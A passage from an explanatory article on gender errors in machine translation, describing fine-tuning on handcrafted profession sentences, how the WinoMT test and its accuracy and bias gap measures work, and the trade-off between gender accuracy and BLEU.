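# Fine-tuning and handcrafted data as remedies for gender errors in machine translation, and how their effect has been measured

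## Why translation systems give people the wrong gender, and what fine-tuning changes

Machine translation systems often give people the wrong grammatical gender. In the English sentence "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy", "doctor" can mean a man or a woman, but a German translation has to use either *Arzt* for a man or *Ärztin* for a woman. A human translator works out that "she" is the doctor, since people usually talk about their own day, and begins with *Die Ärztin*. A system trained on text in which most doctors are men may wrongly begin with *Der Arzt*.

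The example comes from Saunders and Byrne's *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020). To their knowledge, they were the first to address the problem by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a further, usually much smaller, set of examples. Most controlled experiments with fine-tuning as a remedy date from 2020 to 2023. In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi and Bentivogli (2025) reviewed over 100 studies and concluded that the problem has no simple technical fix.

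Translating one noun with the wrong gender can cause errors in other words. Saunders and Byrne's own English-German system translated "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty" as *Der Reiniger haßt den Entwickler, weil er den Raum immer schmutzig lässt*. The developer should have been *die Entwicklerin*. Because the system writes from left to right, it had already made the developer masculine when it reached the pronoun, and it translated "she" as *er* ("he").

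### Sentences that settle gender and sentences that leave it open

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes with which articles, adjectives and other words agree. The class often has nothing to do with a person's gender. Italian *il libro*, "the book", is masculine, and German *Mädchen*, "girl", is neuter (both examples are from Muller, Alastruey and colleagues' *The Gender-GAP Pipeline*, 2023). For most nouns that name a person, though, the class follows the person's gender. *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (2023) distinguishes these grammatical gender languages from notional gender languages such as English, where gender shows only in pronouns and some nouns ("boy", "waitress"), and from genderless languages such as Finnish, where it shows mostly in words for relatives. The problem arises when a system translates from English into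 a grammatical gender language, because the translation must express a gender that the English noun does not.

Often the missing information is elsewhere in the sentence. Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same person, as "the doctor" and "she" do above. A translator who links them knows which form to use. A gender coreference error is a translation that gives a person the wrong grammatical gender even though a pronoun in the source sentence shows which gender is correct.

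"The doctor had been busy" contains no pronoun that shows the doctor's gender. Either German word for "doctor" is a legitimate translation, so no single output counts as a mistake, even if the choices are lopsided in bulk. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) put 157 gender-neutral English words through Google Translate and got 91 masculine and 32 feminine Italian ones. When a sentence leaves the gender open, the sensible treatment is to ask the user or offer both versions. Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have introduced features that rewrite a translation into another gender or form of address, as Michal Měchura notes in the proceedings of EAMT's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)* (2026).

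When a sentence makes a person's gender clear, only one gender is correct in the translation, and gender-aware fine-tuning targets these sentences. The experiments cover almost only masculine and feminine forms; Saunders and Byrne point out that their target languages lack widely accepted forms for non-binary people.

### What the errors cost

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured how much work it takes to correct gender in machine translations. Their 88 participants, all professional translators except for one group of Italian high-school students, edited Google Translate output in Italian, Spanish or German. They edited every sentence into a feminine and a masculine version, with different people producing the two. Averaged over six samples of 250 sentences each, the feminine versions took 2 hours 27 minutes and the masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes. The edit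 rate, roughly the number of edits per hundred words, was 12.74 for the feminine versions and 3.98 for the masculine ones.

Those averages draw heavily on sentences where the English doesn't indicate gender and Google Translate mostly chose the masculine. Only one sample is directly relevant to coreference errors, an English-Italian set from Wikipedia biographies in which the English specifies the gender ("She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore"). The gap there is smaller but still clear. Feminine versions took 36% more time (2:58 against 2:11 hours) and 58% more editing (8.17 against 5.16), and participants changed 142 of the 250 sentences, against 83 for the masculine. Every sentence in these samples mentions a person whose gender the translation must mark, so the difference per page would be smaller in an ordinary text.

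Savoldi and colleagues also calculated that, under a tariff based on the amount of editing, an English-Italian sample of 5,629 words would cost €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine. Under a flat rate, both would cost €177.30, and the translator would do the extra work on the feminine version unpaid. The price difference arises because the tariff goes up once the edit rate passes 10. On the biographies with settled gender, both edit rates stay below 10, so even under this tariff the customer would pay the same for either version and the translator would do the extra work unpaid.

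Some gender errors remain after human correction. Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano (2025), in *Sesgos invisibles*, analysed a 2022–23 experiment in which 29 professionals corrected English-Spanish translations of news from the European Medicines Agency. DeepL had given the agency's head, a woman named Emer Cooke, the masculine title *Director ejecutivo*. Three participants, none of whom had formal training in correcting machine output, left the masculine title unchanged.

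### How skewed data lead to masculine defaults

A neural translation model acquires its behaviour from pairs of sentences, each an original with a human translation. In the design that most of the fine-tuning experiments used, an encoder turns the source sentence into numerical vectors, and a decoder then writes the translation one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, from the encoder's vectors and the tokens already written. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the human translation more probable. For a source sentence x with the translation y₁ … yₙ, it lowers the loss

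L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

over all the pairs in the data.

This formula has no term for gender. If nine in ten of the doctors in the data are men, a model that ignores pronouns and always gives *Arzt* a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33 on the word for doctor (in natural logarithms). Linking the noun to its pronoun could reduce that loss by at most 0.33, compared with 0.69 if half the doctors were women. Many sentences also have no pronoun to link. Skewed data therefore reduce the benefit of learning coreference, and they let the model lower its loss by using the masculine for doctors and, if most nurses in the data are women, the feminine for nurses.

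To measure the skew in the data, Saunders and Byrne counted English sentences with at least one gendered word from a fixed list, such as "he", "she", "man" or "woman". These made up 11–12% of each of their three training sets, and in the English-German set, male sentences outnumbered female ones by 2.4 to 1. In *GFST*, Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021) applied a stricter rule. They counted a sentence as masculine only if it had a masculine pronoun and no feminine pronoun or feminine word, and the reverse for feminine.

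| From English into | Male to female sentences (Saunders and Byrne) | Masculine-only (Choubey and colleagues) | Feminine-only (Choubey and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.4 to 1 | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Hebrew | 1.8 to 1 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 1.1 to 1 | – | – |
| French | – | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Italian | – | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Russian | – | 2.4% | 0.5% |

For German, the stricter count gives nearly seven masculine sentences to one feminine. The counts use different corpora, but they also measure different things, and the Spanish figure shows why that matters. Saunders and Byrne took their Spanish data from United Nations documents and traced the apparent balance largely to phrases such as "violence against women", which give a model no examples of female engineers. A later and much wider count by Muller and colleagues has the same weakness, because its word list contains no pronouns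 and hardly any occupations. They searched web text in 55 languages for words such as "man", "mother" and "grandfather". The average skew was mild, with masculine nouns making up 0.260% of all words and feminine ones 0.212%, and English came out almost even.

Besides unequal numbers, which they call sample bias, Choubey and colleagues list two other sources of bias: label bias, where the human translations in the data render neutral sentences mostly in one gender or get the gender wrong, and over-amplification by the model itself. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models do more than copy frequencies. They studied speech translation, where the speaker's voice can indicate gender as a pronoun does in text. In the training data, the masculine form of the words they examined had an average share of 68–71%. Yet of the 197 feminine words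 that one model produced in Spanish, 173 had a masculine form that was more common in training. When the researchers cut the decoder off from the audio, it was strongly biased toward masculine forms. The model had therefore learned a general masculine default, which information from the input could override.

In text translation, gender cues often fail to override occupational stereotypes, mainly when the cue is feminine. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) tested three widely used models, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, and found that a feminine cue such as "she" often did not produce the feminine form of a stereotypically male occupation. The models did not have the same difficulty with masculine cues.

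Automatic quality scorers, a newer tool, can feed the skew back into the data, because developers use them to filter training sentences and to choose between models. In *FairQE*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scorers prefer the correctly gendered translation when the source makes the gender clear. One of them, COMETKiwi 22, did so in 99.2% of German cases but in only 55.3% of Hindi ones, little better than chance.

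### Fine-tuning and forgetting

One remedy is to balance the training data and retrain the system from scratch. Balancing is fairly easy in English, where a program can swap "he" for "she" and "man" for "woman". In German or Hebrew, the program would have to find and change every word that agrees with the person's gender, then make the matching change on the English side, across millions of sentence pairs. In a plain-language summary, *Mitigating gender bias in machine translation*, Saunders calls retraining inefficient and adds that removing subtle imbalances from huge datasets may be impossible.

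Fine-tuning avoids both jobs. It starts from the trained parameters and lowers the same loss L on a small new set in which women and men appear equally often. Fine-tuning on Saunders and Byrne's smallest set, 388 handcrafted sentences about professions, took only minutes on a single graphics processor. Larger sets of altered training sentences took several hours, and training from scratch takes far longer. Fine-tuning also doesn't require access to the original data, which may be private. Tomalin, Byrne and colleagues (2021), in *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation*, also argue for adapting the model rather than cleaning the data.

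By the same arithmetic as before, if the new data are balanced, a model that still gives every doctor a 0.9 probability of being male has an average loss of 1.20 on that word, so training pushes it strongly away from that default. The model can reduce the loss to 0.69 by raising the probability of feminine forms everywhere, or close to zero by tying the form to the pronoun. A long enough training run should favour the second method. But both methods increase the number of women translated as women, so a score based only on those cases doesn't show which one the model has learned.

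*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) gives an example of this, using sentences about a mechanic. When the context made the mechanic a woman, OPUS-MT used a feminine noun in 72 of 128 Ukrainian outputs, and a debiased version did so in all 128. But debiasing also replaced the model's masculine default with a feminine one, so that it always used a feminine noun when the English left the mechanic's gender open, where the original had always used a masculine one.

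The other danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow data gets worse at translation in general. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters the model uses to translate news reports and legal texts, and the training loss on the new data does not penalize errors on those texts. The damage happens faster when the new sentences are shorter and more uniform.

Researchers watch for it with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a translation and a human reference. It combines the shares p₁ to p₄ of the translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference:

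BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where B is a penalty for output that is too short. Saunders and Byrne computed it on ordinary test sets, such as news for German, before and after fine-tuning. When they trained their English-German model on the 388 sentences until it stopped improving on them, BLEU fell from 42.7 to 36.5.

BLEU is nearly useless for measuring gender errors, because writing *Der Arzt* instead of *Die Ärztin* changes only two words of a sentence. A system can translate every doctor as a man and still score well. Savoldi and colleagues tried a version of BLEU designed to measure gender, which scores the same output against a feminine and a masculine reference and takes the difference. Across their sentences, this difference correlated only weakly with the extra editing (−0.19) and extra time (−0.18) that feminine versions required. The fine-tuning experiments therefore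 report BLEU for general quality and a separate score for gender, usually from WinoMT, a test of 3,888 English sentences with two people and one pronoun each.

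## How the WinoMT test scores a translation

WinoMT, introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019), was the first test to measure gender errors in machine translation across several languages with one automatic method. It needs no reference translations. For each English sentence, a program finds the word that translates one of the people mentioned, identifies that word's grammatical gender and compares it with the gender of the English pronoun.

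### The sentences

Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT from all 3,888 sentences in Winogender and WinoBias. Separate groups had published these two tests in 2018 for English coreference programs, which work out who a pronoun refers to.

In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) wrote the Winogender sentences around 60 occupations, with two templates for each. One pair begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she" and ends either "knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic, or "was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. Each template comes with "she", "he" and "they", and the second person is either specific ("the passenger") or just "someone", which gives 60 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 720 sentences. Rudinger and colleagues collected ten human judgments on each sentence, and 94.9% of the judgments matched the intended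 reading.

WinoBias comes from a 2018 paper by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each sentence mentions two of 40 occupations, and the only pronouns are forms of "he" and "she". In some sentences, working out who the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" is the physician, but if the sentence ends "because he had good credentials", he is probably the secretary. In other sentences, the grammar is enough. In "The chief thanked the nurse and handed him a present", "him" has to be the nurse, since English would use "himself" for the chief.

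The person the pronoun refers to is the primary entity, and the other person is the secondary entity. The primary entity is male in 1,826 sentences and female in 1,822. In the other 240, all from Winogender, the pronoun is "they" and the correct gender is neutral. (The subtotals that Stanovsky and colleagues print for the two sources add up to 1,822 male and 1,826 female, the reverse of their totals, but four sentences make no practical difference.)

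The WinoBias sentences are also labelled as pro-stereotypical or anti-stereotypical. Zhao and colleagues used US labour statistics to decide which gender dominates an occupation. Women made up 90% of nurses and 20% of developers, so a female nurse is pro-stereotypical and a female developer is anti-stereotypical. The rule also assigns a dominant gender to occupations that are nearly balanced, such as editors (52% women) and salespeople (48%). According to *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020), 1,584 WinoMT sentences are pro-stereotypical, 1,584 are anti-stereotypical and 720 are neither.

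The Winogender part has its own flaws. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) found typos and template pairs that were not parallel. In one pair, the counselor tells the patient something in one sentence and the patient tells the counselor something in the other, so a program that always links the pronoun to the first person mentioned gets both right. Coreference programs scored about 10 points lower on average on the paper's corrected and extended version. Winogender supplies less than a fifth of WinoMT, which limits the effect of these flaws on the test.

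### From a sentence to a score

For the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the data file lists the doctor as the primary entity and her gender as female.

The system under test translates the sentence, for example into Spanish as *El doctor le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento*. A program called fast_align then matches the English words with the Spanish ones. It learns the matches from the test sentences and their translations, and here it should link "the doctor" to *el doctor*. A morphological analyser, a program that reads grammatical features from word forms, classifies *el doctor* as masculine. Finally, the scorer compares this with the recorded gender, finds a mismatch and counts an error, whereas it would have counted *la doctora* as correct.

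The scorer doesn't check the gender of the nurse or of the translated pronoun, so a sentence can count as correct even if the noun for the doctor is feminine and the pronoun referring to her is masculine. Google Translate produced the opposite mismatch in Spanish in 2019, when it translated a female baker as *el panadero*, a male baker, but her pronoun as *ella*, "she". It had translated the pronoun correctly without linking it to the noun.

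The analyser depends on the language. Stanovsky and colleagues used the software package spaCy for Spanish, French and Italian, and other tools for Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew and German. In Arabic, the program only looks for a letter that marks the feminine. If it can't find a gender, it records "unknown", which counts as an error.

### The four measures

Accuracy is the share of all sentences in which the primary entity has the correct gender:

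Accuracy = correct sentences / 3,888

The other measures compare groups of sentences. For each gender g, precision P shows how reliable the translations with that gender are, recall R shows how many of the people with that gender the system got right, and F1 combines the two:

P(g) = sentences correctly translated as g / all sentences translated as g

R(g) = sentences correctly translated as g / all sentences whose correct gender is g

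F1(g) = 2 × P(g) × R(g) / (P(g) + R(g))

The three gaps, usually multiplied by 100, are then:

ΔG = F1(masculine) − F1(feminine)

ΔR = R(masculine) − R(feminine)

ΔS = accuracy(pro-stereotypical) − accuracy(anti-stereotypical)

A positive ΔG or ΔR means the system does better on men, and a positive ΔS means it does better when the sentence fits the stereotype. The ideal value of each is zero.

Papers disagree on these definitions, particularly for ΔS. Stanovsky and colleagues describe it as a difference in F1, but Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, notes that their published code uses accuracy. Saunders and Byrne also use accuracy, while Choubey and colleagues use F1.

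The choice of formula can change ΔS considerably. Suppose a system gets the gender of every man right in both sets, but of only 60% of the women in the pro-stereotypical set and 20% in the anti-stereotypical set, and makes the other women masculine. With equal numbers of men and women, the accuracies are 80% and 60%, so ΔS is 20. If we use the average of the masculine and feminine F1 scores instead, ΔS is about 27. ΔS values from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers used the same formula.

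Most papers calculate ΔG from F1, but some describe it loosely. *The power of Prompts* (Sant, Escolano and colleagues, 2024) describes it only as the difference in performance between correctly predicting male and female terms. If a paper instead uses accuracy on masculine and feminine sentences, its ΔG is what Choubey and colleagues call ΔR, which can differ greatly from ΔG calculated from F1.

### Two systems that resolve no coreference

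A system that makes every primary entity masculine gets the 1,826 male sentences right and all the others wrong, for an accuracy of 47.0%. Its masculine recall is 1 and its masculine precision is 1,826/3,888 = 0.470, so its masculine F1 is 0.639. Its feminine recall and F1 are both 0, so ΔG is 63.9 and ΔR is 100. Yet ΔS is close to 0, because about half the people in both the pro- and the anti-stereotypical set are men. Saunders and Byrne warned that a low ΔS can simply mean that a system makes nearly everyone masculine.

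A system that finds a pronoun anywhere in the sentence and gives its gender to both people would score well without working out whom the pronoun refers to, because the scorer checks only the person it refers to. For example, the system would translate the physician and the secretary as men whether "he" was overwhelmed with clients or had good credentials, and both translations would count as correct. Even if it failed all 240 neutral sentences, its accuracy would be 3,648/3,888 = 93.8%, with ΔS and ΔR both at 0. Its ΔG would be −6.2 if it made all the neutral sentences masculine, and about 0 if it split them evenly between masculine and feminine.

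This second system would beat every published score in this section. A high WinoMT accuracy can therefore mean either that the model has learned to link the pronoun to the right person or that it has learned to use feminine nouns in any sentence with "she". Fine-tuning on sentences with only one person rewards both equally. Telling them apart requires looking at the secondary entity, as a later measure, ΔL2, does.

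In practice, systems tend to fail the neutral sentences. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of six models translating into Italian, overall and by gender. For all six, the correct masculine and feminine sentences account for the whole overall figure, so the neutral sentences added practically nothing. For most systems, then, the highest attainable score is about 94%.

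*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* uses a stricter count. It pairs sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", and a pair counts only if the system gets both versions right. This exposes stereotypes and masculine defaults. OPUS-MT had an accuracy of 42.6% into Italian but got only 6.1% of the pairs right. A system that always chose the masculine would get no pairs right, but one that gave everyone the pronoun's gender would get them all, so this measure doesn't show whether a system has worked out who the pronoun refers to either.

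A system that picks genders by coin flip has an accuracy of about 47% and expected gaps of zero. *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues, 2023) likewise notes that random genders would be unbiased but would show very poor coreference. The gaps measure how evenly a system distributes its errors, so they mean little without the accuracy.

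### The commercial systems of 2019

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems. Each cell gives accuracy, ΔG and ΔS, in that order.

| From English into | SYSTRAN | Amazon Translate | Microsoft Translator | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 45.6 / 46.3 / 15.0 | 59.4 / 15.4 / 22.3 | 47.3 / 36.8 / 23.2 | 53.1 / 23.4 / 21.3 |
| French | 45.0 / 44.0 / 9.4 | 55.2 / 17.7 / 24.9 | 44.7 / 36.4 / 29.7 | 63.6 / 6.4 / 26.7 |
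| Italian | 38.9 / 47.5 / 9.4 | 42.4 / 27.8 / 18.5 | 39.8 / 39.8 / 17.0 | 39.6 / 32.9 / 21.5 |
| Russian | 37.3 / 44.1 / 9.3 | 39.7 / 34.7 / 9.2 | 36.8 / 42.1 / 8.5 | 37.7 / 36.8 / 11.4 |
| Ukrainian | 28.9 / 22.4 / 12.9 | – | 41.3 / 46.9 / 11.8 | 38.4 / 43.6 / 10.8 |
| Hebrew | 46.6 / 20.5 / 24.5 | 50.5 / 10.3 / 47.3 | 48.1 / 14.9 / 32.9 | 53.7 / 7.9 / 37.8 |
| Arabic | 47.0 / 49.4 / 5.3 | 49.8 / 38.5 / 19.0 | 47.3 / 48.3 / 13.4 | 48.5 / 43.7 / 16.1 |
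| German | 48.6 / 34.5 / 10.3 | 62.4 / 12.0 / 16.7 | 74.1 / 0.0 / 30.2 | 59.4 / 12.5 / 12.5 |

In 15 of the 31 combinations, accuracy was below the 47.0% that a system would get by making everyone masculine. This is possible because the scorer also counts words whose gender it can't identify as errors. ΔS was positive in every combination and lowest, at 5.3, for SYSTRAN's Arabic translations. That low value probably arose because SYSTRAN made most people masculine regardless of occupation, rather than because it was the least stereotyped system, since its accuracy in Arabic was 47.0% and its ΔG was 49.4, the largest of all.

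Microsoft's system relied heavily on stereotypes when translating into German, as its ΔS of 30.2 shows, even though its German output had the highest accuracy in the table and equal masculine and feminine scores (a ΔG of 0.0). Errors on female developers lower the feminine score and errors on male nurses lower the masculine score, so the two can cancel out in ΔG.

ΔG can also be small when a system clearly prefers the masculine. The English-German baseline of Choubey and colleagues had an accuracy of 75.5% and a ΔG of only 0.4, but a ΔR of 18.8. If none of the neutral sentences counted as correct, these figures imply that it gave the correct gender to about 90% of the men and 71% of the women.

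The gap disappears from ΔG because F1 includes precision. When the system translates a woman or a neutral person as masculine, its masculine precision falls, and so does its masculine F1. A system that gets every man and 70% of the women right, and makes everyone else masculine, has a ΔR of 30. Its ΔG would be 4.6 without the neutral sentences, but is −0.1 with them. Choubey and colleagues proposed ΔR for this reason, and it is the better measure of whether fine-tuning has helped women as much as men.

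Stanovsky and colleagues also raised accuracy with a cue unrelated to coreference, by putting "pretty" before every female primary entity and "handsome" before every male one. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. The adjective presumably helped where the pronoun hadn't because it stands right next to the noun. This isn't a practical remedy, since someone has to know the entity's gender before choosing the adjective.

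These scores are now out of date. In Italian, the best commercial system of 2019 reached 42.4%, while Manna and colleagues list 57.0% for NLLB-200 and 60.9% for mBART. But the imbalance between men and women remains. mBART got the gender right for 83.2% of the men and 46.5% of the women, a ΔR of 36.7.

### Czech, Polish and the WMT 2020 systems

In 2020, WinoMT became part of the evaluation at WMT, an annual conference where research groups and companies enter translation systems for comparison. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, scored the systems entered for German, Russian, Czech and Polish. WinoMT had not covered Czech or Polish before.

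For Czech and Polish, the original procedure left the gender of 10–15% of the sentences unknown. Kocmi and colleagues therefore listed the usual translations of each occupation in all their grammatical forms and had the program check this list first. That reduced the unknowns to under 2%, whereas in Russian, which had no such list, they stayed at about 13%. Kocmi and colleagues also dropped the neutral sentences and a few occupations without a suitable translation, which left 3,418 sentences for Czech and 3,136 for Polish. Scores for these two languages are not directly comparable with those for the other languages, because systems no longer lose points on sentences with "they".

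The best accuracies were 83.6% in Czech, 75.9% in German, 71.2% in Polish and 47.7% in Russian. The most accurate Czech system was trained on whole documents instead of separate sentences, which Kocmi and colleagues suggest may have helped it with coreference. It still had a ΔS of 22.7. Every system did better on the pro-stereotypical sentences.

Systems with higher BLEU scores tended to have higher gender accuracy (a correlation of 0.66). But more accurate systems also tended to have a higher ΔS, and Kocmi and colleagues concluded that better systems rely more on stereotypes. At least part of this pattern could instead come from how ΔS is calculated. The weakest Polish system had an accuracy of 46.1%, a ΔG of 50.3 and a ΔS of 4.3, close to the scores of a system that makes everyone masculine. A system has to produce feminine forms fairly often before it can assign them by stereotype. When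 a poor system improves, its ΔS can therefore rise even though it makes fewer errors on women in male-dominated jobs. The same can happen when fine-tuning improves a model that started with a strong masculine default.

### How often the scorer is wrong

To check the automatic scores, Stanovsky and colleagues sampled 100 translations for each system and language and had two native speakers mark the gender of the primary entity. The program's labels matched theirs in over 85% of cases for every system and language, and in 87% on average. The annotators agreed with each other in only 90% of cases because some translations were too garbled to judge. Yehudai and colleagues later found over 90% agreement in a smaller check of a related method. With the word lists, Kocmi and colleagues reached 96.3% agreement in Czech and 98.8% in Polish.

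An error rate of about 13% is tolerable for the large differences in the 2019 table, but it makes gains of one or two points hard to interpret. The errors are also not random. Several come from the languages themselves:

- In Hebrew, the masculine and feminine words for "baker" look the same without vowel marks.
- The shortened French and Italian article *l'* is the same for both genders.
- Spanish *sastre* ("tailor") and French *soldat* ("soldier") have no feminine form, so a reasonable translation of a female tailor can count as wrong.
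- Italian *la guardia* ("the guard") is grammatically feminine but can refer to a man. Choubey and colleagues found the scorer marking it wrong in a sentence about a male guard.

Kocmi and colleagues scored some of these cases more leniently. In Czech, they counted words with the same form for men and women, such as *vedoucí* ("supervisor"), as correct. In Polish, where 16 of the occupations have no feminine form in a standard dictionary, they also accepted the masculine noun with *pani* ("Mrs") in front. Even so, the systems produced a correct feminine form for such words only 1.5% of the time. A low score for women can therefore reflect the target language's vocabulary as well as how well the model handles the pronoun.

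Alignment is another weak point. Kappl translated 288 of the sentences into German and tested translation from German into seven other languages. A German noun such as *Managerin* shows that the manager is a woman, so the system doesn't need the pronoun. Google Translate still scored only 52.0% into Italian and 66.8% into Spanish. Some of the errors were real, such as translating *Managerin* as the masculine *el gerente* in Spanish. But the scoring program also failed to find a gender unusually often, probably because fast_align had trouble with German sentence structure. Kappl notes that the true accuracies might be higher.

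Unknowns can also affect the measured gains from fine-tuning. If a model used to translate "hairdresser" as "hair salon" and learns the proper word from a list of professions, the scorer can now identify a gender, and accuracy may rise without any change in how the model uses pronouns. Readers can check for this if a paper reports the share of unknowns before and after fine-tuning.

Stanovsky and colleagues also acknowledged that the sentences are artificial and that a system could easily overfit to a test of this size. Later tests such as MT-GenEval use natural text instead. The risk of overfitting is greatest when the fine-tuning data resemble the test, with short English sentences that each pair an occupation with "his" or "her".

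## Fine-tuning on 388 handcrafted sentences about professions

In 2020, Saunders and Byrne wrote 388 sentences for fine-tuning, all following one template in which a person with a profession finishes "his" or "her" work. Fine-tuning on these sentences raised the gender accuracy of an English-German model from 60.1% to between 74% and 85%, depending on how the researchers limited the loss of general translation quality.

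### Unbiased language as a domain

In machine translation, a domain is a type of text with its own vocabulary and style, such as patents or medical reports. A model trained on news often translates medical reports badly. The usual remedy is domain adaptation, which means fine-tuning the model on a small sample of medical reports. Danielle Saunders was studying domain adaptation for her PhD when she saw a presentation about gender bias. In the University of Cambridge's *A new approach to addressing gender bias in machine translation*, she recalls wondering whether the same method could adapt a model to language without gender bias.

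Saunders's later survey, *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), defends treating such language as a domain, even though a female engineer can appear in a patent as easily as in a news report. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses have their own distribution of words, as medical reports do. The model has to translate them better without translating everything else worse, and retraining it on all the old data might reinforce the bias. Researchers already had methods for adapting models under these conditions.

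However, the comparison is flawed because a model can adapt to medical reports largely by using medical words more often. If it adapted to gender-balanced sentences in the same way, the only change would be that it produced more feminine nouns.

### The sentences and the three models

Each sentence follows the template "The [profession] finished [his/her] work." Saunders and Byrne took the professions from an existing list based on US labour statistics and merged specialised titles, so that industrial engineers and locomotive engineers both became "engineer". That left 194 professions, each used once with "his" and once with "her". For each target language, they translated the masculine and feminine templates by hand, translated the professions with a machine translation system, and checked the results.

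Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, print the sentences for "trainer":

| Language | With "his" | With "her" |
|---|---|---|
| English | the trainer finished his work | the trainer finished her work |
| German | der Trainer beendete seine Arbeit | die Trainerin beendete ihre Arbeit |
| Spanish | el entrenador terminó su trabajo | la entrenadora terminó su trabajo |

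In Spanish, *su* means both "his" and "her", so only the article and the noun change with gender. In German the possessive changes too, but the decoder generates it after the noun. When the model chooses between *Trainer* and *Trainerin*, its only information about the trainer's gender therefore comes from the English "his" or "her", either directly or through the German article it has just generated.

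Saunders and Byrne trained one model for each of three target languages, which differ in grammar and in the amount of data available. They trained the German model on 17.6 million sentence pairs released for the WMT news translation task, the Spanish model on 10 million pairs of United Nations text, and the Hebrew model on only 185,000 pairs from TED talks. They started the Hebrew model from the finished German one, which raised its BLEU score and shortened its training. They measured BLEU on about 3,000 news sentences each for German and Spanish and about 1,000 sentences from talks for Hebrew. The Spanish model was therefore trained on diplomatic documents but tested on news, which probably contributed to its low score.

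Before fine-tuning, the three models were roughly as good on WinoMT as the commercial systems of 2019. In each language, the model beat at least one of the four systems on every measure. All three models translated more people as men than as women. The ratio was 3.4 to 1 for the German model, 2.2 to 1 for the Hebrew model and 6.3 to 1 for the Spanish model.

### Accuracy gained and BLEU lost

Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned each model on the handcrafted set in several ways. Early stopping ended training once BLEU on a separate set of ordinary sentences had dropped by 5%. Training to convergence continued until the loss on the 388 sentences had roughly stopped falling. They also tried Elastic Weight Consolidation, a penalty against forgetting, and lattice rescoring, in which the converged model corrects only the gender of the original model's translations. Each cell gives BLEU, then WinoMT accuracy.

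| Model | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.7 / 60.1 | 27.8 / 49.6 | 23.8 / 51.3 |
| Fine-tuned, early stopping | 40.8 / 78.3 | 26.7 / 68.6 | 22.9 / 65.7 |
| Fine-tuned to convergence | 36.5 / 85.3 | 25.3 / 72.4 | 22.5 / 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned with Elastic Weight Consolidation | 42.2 / 74.2 | 27.2 / 67.8 | 23.3 / 65.2 |
| Baseline output rescored by the converged model | 42.5 / 81.7 | 27.7 / 68.4 | 23.6 / 63.8 |

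Most of the accuracy gain comes early, with little loss in BLEU. The German model gained 18.2 points of accuracy and lost 1.9 points of BLEU before early stopping. Continuing to convergence added only 7.0 points of accuracy and lowered BLEU by another 4.3. For the Hebrew model, the same step added 6.9 points of accuracy and lowered BLEU by only 0.4.

These gains are far larger than those from the gender-swapped training sentences in the same paper, which raised German accuracy to 64.0% at best. The 388 sentences could outweigh 17.6 million because most of the feminine nouns were probably already in the German model's training data, and it only had to learn to use them more readily. The handcrafted sentences train it to do this repeatedly and teach it little else. At convergence, the German model translated slightly more people as women than as men.

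The converged German model translates general text poorly, with a BLEU score of 36.5. Elastic Weight Consolidation and lattice rescoring each achieve much of its gender accuracy without that loss of general translation quality.

### Elastic Weight Consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, devised Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) to let a network learn one task after another. It adds a penalty to the training loss for changing parameters that matter to the old task. In Saunders and Byrne's version, the model minimises

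L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ × Σⱼ Fⱼ × (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

where the sum runs over all the parameters of the model:

- L(θ) is the ordinary translation loss on the handcrafted sentences, and θ stands for the current values of all the parameters.
- θⱼᴮ is the value that parameter j had in the original, biased model. The squared difference grows as fine-tuning moves the parameter away from it.
- Fⱼ is the Fisher information of parameter j, which measures how sharply the loss on the original data rises when that parameter moves. Saunders and Byrne estimated it from samples of the original training data.
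- λ sets the strength of the penalty. At zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning, and at a very high value the model can hardly change.

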